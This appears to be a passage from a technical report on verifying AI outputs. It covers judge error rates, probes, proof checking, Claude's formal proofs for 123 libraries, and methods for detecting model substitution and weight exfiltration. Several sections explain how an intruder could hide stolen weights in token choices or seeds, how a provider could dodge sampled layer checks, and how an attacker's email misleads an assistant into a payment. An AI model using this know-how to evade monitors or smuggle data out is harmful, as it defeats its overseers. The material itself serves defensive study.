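This calculation assumes that all questions are equally hard. When they aren't, trying again lowers the share of accepted answers that are correct. In the extreme case, the model always gets 70% of the questions right and the other 30% wrong. One try still gives 91.7%. With unlimited tries, the verifier eventually accepts a wrong answer to every hard question, and the share drops to 70%, the same as with no verifier.

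Repeated tries help less when some problems are much harder than others. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. Iyengar notes that if every problem were equally hard, ten tries would include a right answer for 96% of them. The measured figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Extra tries go mostly to problems like these, where nearly every candidate answer is wrong.

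### Stronger models and fixed tests

The rate a also depends on the model that writes the answers. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, using the original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests as the standard for correctness. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. The rank correlation between a model's accuracy and this rate was 0.97, and 0.95 for ten models on a second set of programming problems. Stroebl and colleagues had reported the same pattern in 2024.

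A likely reason is that a strong model's remaining mistakes involve rare cases, which a small test suite also tends to leave out. GPT-4o is an old model, so these figures don't show how today's models would do on today's tests.

Accepted answers from the stronger model can still be more reliable, because fewer of its answers are wrong. Suppose the tests accept every right program, and the two models are right 10% and 90% of the time. By the formula, 88.1% of the weak model's accepted programs are correct, compared with 96.7% of the strong model's. But an operator who upgraded the model and kept using the old measurement, a = 1.5%, would expect about 0.2% of accepted programs to be wrong, when the true figure would be 3.3%.

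Verifiers that give a score can also accept more wrong answers from a larger model, but this is easier to fix than with a test suite. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 scoring models passed wrong mathematics answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model more often than wrong answers from an 8-billion-parameter one. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did so, which is what chance would give. A test suite has no threshold to reset, so someone has to write better tests.

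### Judges that make the same mistakes

Suppose two judging models each accept 20% of wrong answers, and the harness releases an answer only if both accept it. If their errors are independent, they jointly accept 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of wrong answers. If they err on exactly the same answers, they jointly accept 20%, and the second judge adds nothing. For judges with the same rate a and a correlation r between their errors, the joint rate is

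a² + r × a(1 − a)

With r = 0.5, it is 12%. This formula gives a correlation of about 0.4 between the errors of the two judges in Yang's test of agent actions.

Iyengar found that the errors of eight judging models overlapped strongly on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. On average, a judge accepted about half of the wrong answers. If the judges' errors had been independent, six or more of them would have accepted roughly 15% of the wrong answers, but the actual share was a third.

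Taking a majority vote among such judges can make matters worse, because it reinforces the verdict most of them already give. On MATH-500, raising the number of judge calls per answer from one to nine increased acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. Voting improves reliability only if acceptance of right answers grows by a larger factor than acceptance of wrong ones, and here it grew by a smaller factor. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, however, nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. The share of questions that ended with a right answer rose by 1.2 points when the model wrote four candidate answers and by 4.8 points when it wrote 64.

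An operator could not have predicted this difference from the judges themselves, so it has to be measured on a sample of the actual work. Iyengar counts one judge call as equal to generating one answer, so a candidate checked with nine calls counts as ten generations, compared with one for an unchecked candidate. He counts running a test suite as zero.

### Checking a model against itself

A harness without tests or a second model can use a self-check. SAFESHIELD, a safety system for small models, has the model answer the same question several more times with different random settings and compares the meanings of the answers, because disagreement suggests that the model is guessing.

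*SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) tested this check on 400 answers, 64 of which contained invented facts. With five samples, the check scored 0.723 on a measure of how well it separates those answers from the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its F1 score, which combines the share of wrong answers it caught with the share of its flags that were correct, was 0.427. Flagging every answer would have scored 0.276. If the check caught 70% of the wrong answers, for example, an F1 of 0.427 would mean that about two-thirds of its flags were false. The check still did better than asking the model once whether the answer was right, which scored 0.607 on the first measure and 0.348 on F1.

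SAFESHIELD also checks answers against documents. It retrieves passages before the model answers, then prompts the model to judge whether they support the answer. On 200 examples, the decision to release or block was right 96.0% of the time when this check had the passages and 69.5% when it didn't. Most of the difference came from needless blocks, since the share of answers blocked rose from 5.5% to 34.0% without the passages. A pass means only that the answer agrees with the passages, so if the passage is the attacker's email, an answer that repeats the false account number passes.

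Output checks add a noticeable delay. In tests with the input checks switched off, the average request took 4.0 seconds with all the output checks and 2.4 seconds without them. Zhou and colleagues warn against treating such differences as the time added by a single stage. The requests in this test were also harmful ones, which a model often refuses with a short reply.

*HARISSA* (Alkiek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) avoids the extra samples by using probes on the model's activations, like those that detect harmful requests. It trains the model and its probes on questions with known answers. Before the model writes anything, one probe estimates whether it will succeed. Once the answer is finished, another estimates whether it is right. If the model's first, quick answer looks wrong, it reasons at length and tries again. If the second answer also looks wrong, the question goes to a person. The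 table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter model on medical exam questions, before any questions go to a person.

| Method | Accuracy | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 78.8% | 9.8 seconds |
| Majority of three direct answers | 80.0% | 29.1 seconds |
| Long reasoning every time | 86.2% | 81.0 seconds |
| HARISSA | 85.7% | 33.0 seconds |

Taking three samples tripled the time but gained only 1.2 points, presumably because the model often repeated its mistakes. The probes added no measurable delay. HARISSA spent its time reasoning about the 29% of questions whose direct answers looked wrong.

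When HARISSA could also hand questions to a person, it handed over 8.7% of them, which removed 32% of the wrong answers. The check therefore accepted about 95% of right answers but also about 68% of wrong ones, so the share of delivered answers that were correct rose only from 85.7% to about 89%. That is a useful gain for almost no computation, but a hospital could not assume an answer was correct because it passed the check. The method also requires access to the model's internals and a set of graded questions from the same kind of work, and Alkiek and colleagues cite earlier research in which such probes transferred poorly to other datasets.

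### Proof-carrying code

A proof can be very hard to find and still easy to check. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) uses this difference to let a computer safely run programs from untrusted sources. Each program comes with a proof that it is safe, which the computer checks before running it. The usual alternative, a digital signature, only establishes who made the program, and even trusted people make mistakes and occasionally act maliciously.

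In proof-carrying code, the producer does the hard part:

1. The user publishes a safety policy. It lists the permitted operations, the conditions for each, and what must be true when the program starts and ends.
2. The producer writes the program and derives a verification condition from it. This is a logical statement which, if true, means that the program obeys the policy.
3. The producer proves the statement and attaches the proof to the program.
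4. The user's computer derives the verification condition again from the program it received, checks the proof against it, and runs the program only if the proof is valid.

The derivation works backward through the program. Let C(i) be the condition for instruction i and everything after it. If instruction i loads a value from memory address x into register d, then

C(i) = "x is an address the program may read" and C(i+1), with the loaded value in place of d

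If the program contains a loop, the producer also has to supply an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass through the loop. Finding invariants and proofs can take a long time, but the producer does it only once. The user's computer checks the proof quickly and can then run the program any number of times without checking again.

Tampering with the program or its proof doesn't let an attacker break the policy. Changing the program normally changes the verification condition, so the old proof no longer matches it. If someone alters both and they still pass the check, the altered program also obeys the policy. The user therefore has to trust only the checking software and the policy.

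The same reasoning applies when the producer is a language model. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense in a proof, because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. A proof checker differs most from the other verifiers in how rarely it accepts a wrong answer. For the property in the specification, that rate (*a*) is close to zero, so a harness can let a model try thousands of times without making the accepted answers less reliable.

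### Proofs for 123 libraries

Writing formal proofs for most software used to take years of expert work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with Theorem, a verification company, in which Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to make it crash. The researchers turned the expected outcome of these tests into a specification. For a program f, it says roughly:

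for every input x smaller than 64 MB, f(x) exits normally

A no-crash proof rules out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions (built-in checks that stop the program when something is wrong). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude wrote such proofs for 239 test programs in a few weeks. The core of Rocq, an established proof system, checked the proofs.

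OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total length of the proofs at about 180 million lines, or some 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. It also reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. In such cases, a failed proof attempt is useful because it leads to the bug.

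The guarantee covers only the tested entry points in the libraries. It holds for a mathematical model of a computer with a RISC-V processor, Linux, a fixed amount of memory and one thread of execution. Where Claude had to patch a library first, the proof covers only the patched version. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes and has invited others to check them.

RISC-V is an easier target for verification than x86, which is much more widely used. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a machine-checked proof covering a complete x86 program as Linux runs it. Both projects worked on compiled code instead of source code, so neither proof relies on a bug-free compiler.

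### The specification and what the user wanted

A program can satisfy "exits normally" and still be useless. An image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file would pass. The property is valuable for security because attackers exploit memory errors, but it doesn't guarantee that the program's output is correct.

Stronger specifications can leave similar gaps. Lorica describes lean-zip, a compression program with a proof that compressing and then decompressing any data returns the original. A program that left the data unchanged would also meet that specification without saving any space, so someone has to notice that a requirement about size is missing. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. They work for a company that sells this service, but the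 examples support their claim.

A proof may also concern a simplified model rather than the program people run. Category's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes proofs about a blockchain's rules for ensuring that accounts can pay their fees. The work exposed a design bug before anyone had started writing the software. But the original proof covered only a model of the rules, and Category later had to prove separately that the actual function behaved like the model.

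The software that a proved program runs on can also fail. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes describes fuzzing a verified version of the zlib compression library and finding a memory overflow in the runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. The part of Lean that checks proofs was not at fault. A second bug, which could make the program unavailable, was in an area the specification didn't cover.

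Users may not know what a verification covers. In February 2026, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) described five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries that Cryspen had promoted as formally verified. Bhargavan (2026) replied in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that companies need to document exactly what they have verified, against which specification and under what assumptions. Cryspen began revising its documentation that week.

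A specification for the assistant's program might require the result to equal the sum of all invoices marked unpaid. A proof would rule out every error in the addition, but it would not reveal that one of the invoices is forged or that the user expected the program to subtract a refund. If a model also wrote the specification from the user's request, a proof checker can't confirm that it matches what the user meant. A person or a judging model still has to check that, and each has its own error rate.

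## Checking which model produced an output

Inference verification checks whether an output came from the agreed model with the agreed settings. Some safeguards, such as checking a payment's recipient, work the same way whichever model is used, but others depend on the model. A company may have chosen a model because it resists prompt injection, or set a verifier's threshold using that model's answers, and it loses this protection if a different model answers its requests. A provider could substitute a cheaper model, a software fault could change how the model samples tokens, or an intruder could take over the server.

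*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found signs of model substitution at "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. Of 24 endpoints tested from three such services, 11 failed a test meant to identify a model from its answers. A failure suggests substitution but doesn't prove it. The resold models also performed differently from the official ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. Scores for harmful answers ranged from below the official model's to nearly twice as high, so a safety test of the official model would not have predicted how the resold one behaved.

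Ordinary commercial services have the problem too. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models gave answers that were statistically incompatible with the published weights. Faults can also go unnoticed. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug that for weeks kept Anthropic's service from choosing the most likely tokens, so some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

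### Why a second run can differ

A verifier can test an output by giving the same request to a trusted copy of the model and comparing the answers. Two honest runs can differ because each token is normally chosen at random. The verifier can remove this source of variation by reusing the original run's seed, the number from which software generates its "random" choices.

Hardware arithmetic is harder to control. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change the result. If each result is rounded to three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, but 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. The order in which a graphics chip adds numbers depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests it is processing. If two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then builds on a different token. Karvonen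 and colleagues cite a test in which one model received the same prompt 1,000 times, with random sampling turned off, and produced 80 different answers.

### Token-DiFR, step by step

Token-DiFR, the main method in *DiFR*, measures how far an output departs from a trusted run instead of requiring an exact match.

1. The provider and the verifier share the seed and the sampling settings.
2. For each possible next token *i*, the provider's software adds noise to the model's score and picks the token with the highest total. With score ℓ, temperature T (a setting that controls randomness) and noise g from the seed, the total is zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ.
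3. The verifier feeds the prompt and the provider's finished answer into a trusted copy of the model. One pass gives the scores at every position. Each position follows the provider's actual text, so one mismatch doesn't throw off the rest.
4. The verifier regenerates the noise from the seed and finds the token it would have picked. The margin is the total for that token minus the total for the token the provider returned. It is zero if they match.
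5. The verifier caps extreme margins, averages them over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold based on honest runs.

Here is one position with T = 1 and invented numbers:

| Next token | Model's score | Noise from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| due | 4.6 | 0.7 | 5.3 |
| paid | 5.0 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| late | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2.1 |

The verifier expects "due". If the provider returned "paid", the margin is 0.1, which rounding could easily explain. If it returned "late", the margin is 3.2, which rounding is unlikely to explain.

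In honest runs, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. A faulty setup often matches on more than 95% of tokens, so the method needs many tokens to tell the two apart.

### What Token-DiFR detects

Karvonen and colleagues changed one setting at a time and measured how well the average margin separated faulty runs from honest ones. The table shows results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of their three models. The scores count only performance at false alarm rates below 1%. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

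| Change | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Model weights stored in 4 bits instead of 16 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Model's working memory stored in 8 bits | 0.59 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The paper's headline figure, above 0.999 for 4-bit weights within 300 tokens, summarizes performance across all false alarm rates. An operator who can tolerate only a few false alarms needs somewhat more text. The method missed the temperature change because the honest runs came from different chips and so already varied. When the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider, the method detected the temperature change within a few thousand tokens.

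The check costs the provider nothing extra. The verifier has to run the model, but processing a finished answer typically has three to five times the throughput of generating one. At a few dollars per million tokens, checking 10,000 tokens costs a few cents.

The verifier needs the model's weights, so a company can check its own servers and anyone can check a provider of an open-weight model. Customers of a closed model can only run statistical tests on the text they receive. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) shows that the accuracy of these tests can vary widely between models. A simple text classifier detected 4-bit weights perfectly in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model but did little better than chance on an 8-billion-parameter one.

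Clients who can't share a seed can turn off random sampling and run Token-DiFR on the output. Karvonen and colleagues checked five public providers of Llama 3.1 8B this way. Two gave results consistent with their advertised settings, and three departed further from the reference. Two of those three used an older template for formatting the conversation, which probably explains much of the difference. A large difference therefore doesn't prove that a provider is running a worse model. A dishonest provider could also run the right model only for requests that look like this test.

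### Committing to the computation

A cryptographic commitment is a short value that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. Once a provider has sent the commitment, it can't claim that the data was different. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) uses commitments to let a client check an inference without a graphics chip or a second run of the model.

The provider runs the model, commits to the activations from every layer, and sends the commitment with the answer. The verifier chooses which layers and entries to inspect only after receiving the commitment. The provider then returns the requested values with short proofs that they match the commitment.

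The proofs rely on a fact about polynomials. The provider encodes its activations as the values of a polynomial f. If f(ω) really equals y, then f(x) − y divides exactly by x − ω. For example, let f(x) = x² + 1. The claim f(2) = 5 gives x² − 4, which is (x − 2)(x + 2). The false claim f(2) = 6 gives x² − 5, which leaves a remainder. TensorCommitments uses polynomials in several variables, for which the provider must find q₁ to qₘ such that

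f(x₁, …, xₘ) − y = Σ qᵢ × (xᵢ − ωᵢ)

The verifier tests this equation in encrypted form, at a secret point that nobody should know.

A valid proof shows that the provider hasn't changed its recorded numbers, but those numbers could still come from the wrong model. So the verifier also recomputes a chosen entry from its recorded inputs and the agreed model's weights, and checks that the result is close enough to the recorded value.

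Baser and colleagues compared the system with zkLLM, which proves every operation cryptographically, and TOPLOC, which records a fingerprint of the last layer's activations for a verifier to reproduce. The times are for Llama 2 13B, which took 10.165 seconds to answer.

| Method | Added time for provider | Time for verifier | Verifier's graphics memory | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 803 s | 3.95 s | none | 100% |
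| TOPLOC | 0.141 s | 0.081 s | 71 GB | 82.59% |
| TensorCommitments | 0.099 s | 0.012 s | none | 96.02% |

The overhead of TensorCommitments is 0.97% of the inference time for the provider and 0.12% for the verifier. It is this cheap because it inspects only a sample. Suppose a provider has tampered with one layer, the verifier inspects that layer with probability p, and a share ρ of the layer's entries are wrong. If the verifier samples k entries, then

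chance of acceptance ≤ 1 − p × (1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ)

With p = 0.5, ρ = 0.1 and k = 20, a single altered answer could pass up to 56% of the time. If the checks are independent, ten altered answers would all pass at most 0.3% of the time.

Choosing which layers to inspect involves a trade-off. When the verifier always inspected the most influential layers, a provider that knew this could always escape detection by tampering with other layers, but only 3.98% of attacks both escaped and changed the output. When the verifier chose layers at random, 19.82% of attacks escaped, and 10.62% both escaped and changed the output. The method also requires a trusted party to perform a one-time setup, and a dishonest setup would make the commitments worthless.

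Full proofs avoid the gaps that sampling leaves, but they still require 1,000 to 10,000 times the original computation, according to *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026). Even sampled proofs can be slow. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports about 13.9 hours for one inference with Llama 2 70B, most of it spent running the model in the whole-number arithmetic that the proof requires. Verifying the proof took 46.3 seconds on an ordinary processor, without the model's weights.

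### Limiting theft through ordinary answers

An intruder who controls a model's server may want to steal the weights. The company can block unusual network connections, but the server has to send answers to users, one of whom could be an accomplice. The intruder can hide data in the choice between plausible tokens, and the answers would still read normally.

In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) restrict this channel by reducing how many tokens the server could return at each position without raising suspicion. If a verifier would accept any token in a set A at some position, the intruder's choice there carries at most log₂|A| bits. A free choice among 131,072 tokens carries 17 bits, while a position where the seed leaves only one acceptable token carries none. If 2 positions in every 100 have two acceptable tokens and the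 rest have one, the intruder gets at most 2 bits per 100 tokens.

In Rinberg and colleagues' system, a trusted gateway logs every request, answer and seed, and a separate server reruns a secret random sample of the requests. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, they calculate that this cuts the information an intruder could send out undetected by more than 99.5%. Stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends out about that much text each day would then take more than 200 days instead of one. The paper gives the false positive rate as below 1% in its abstract and as 0.01% in its introduction. They assume that the intruder can't alter the log, predict the sample, compromise the verification server or send data by another route, such as the timing of answers.

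Rinberg and colleagues left open how to combine evidence from many responses. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested one option, which was to raise an alarm at the first token that the earlier method rated dangerous. Within 250 responses, this rule raised a false alarm in at least 98.4% of honest streams of traffic. It also missed every attack by an intruder who didn't know the seed.

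Their replacement keeps a running total of evidence, which starts at 1 and changes after each response:

new total = old total × (1 + λ(A − q))

A is 1 if the response contains a mismatch with a margin above a set size, and 0 otherwise. The rate q is a cautious estimate of how often A is 1 in honest traffic, and the monitor sets λ before it sees the response. With q = 0.1 and λ = 5, a response multiplies the total by 5.5 if A is 1 and halves it if A is 0. If A is 1 in exactly 10% of honest responses, the average multiplier is 1, so honest traffic does not tend to increase the total. The monitor averages seven such totals, each for a different margin, and raises an alarm at 200. The chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs, provided that the prompts, hardware and software stay like those used for calibration.

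The new monitor raised no false alarms in the tests. It caught every stream from an intruder without the seed, typically within 6 to 14 responses. Intruders who knew the seed were harder to catch. With Qwen3-32B, the monitor detected every stream that leaked 0.0258 bits per token, but with Qwen3-30B-A3B it detected none within 250 responses, even at 0.0304 bits per token. The defense protects weights much better than small secrets. At 0.0304 bits per token, stealing a terabyte of weights would take about 260 trillion tokens, while stealing a 256-bit encryption key would take about 8,400 tokens, or some 30 responses of the length in the test.

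The seed can also carry information. *Steganography Without Modification* (Mächtle et al., 2026) describes a channel that uses the seed to send 32 bits per interaction while the model runs normally. The system should therefore not let an intruder choose the seed, though sending a terabyte at that rate would take 250 billion interactions.

Exact reruns would leave an intruder much less room to avoid detection. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, got bit-for-bit identical results by matching the chip type, software, number format, division of work among chips and number of requests in the batch. Only the number of requests normally changes while a service is running, and recording it takes one number per step. Some older software for compressed models still gave varying results, and 4 of 20 repeated runs differed in *Seal, Then Sample*, so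 an operator would have to test whether reruns match on its own system. The provider would also have to disclose its exact setup.

### The right model and the wrong payment

All these methods check where an output came from, not whether it is safe or correct. If the attacker's email deceives the invoice assistant, the call for the fraudulent payment still passes because the agreed model proposed it.

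Most of the methods also spot-check answers after they have been sent. If a verifier rechecks 1% of answers at random, it has a 95% chance of sampling at least one of 300 altered answers, but only a 1% chance of sampling any particular one. This is enough to expose a provider that routinely substitutes a cheaper model, but not to stop one forged payment.

A harness could hold each payment until a check finishes, but a single tool call is too short for Token-DiFR to give a reliable result. With 30 tokens, it scored 0.61 at detecting 4-bit weights, on the scale where 0.5 is chance. Passing one check also doesn't verify the model used for later requests, because a service can change the model behind an endpoint at any time, as Zhang and colleagues point out.
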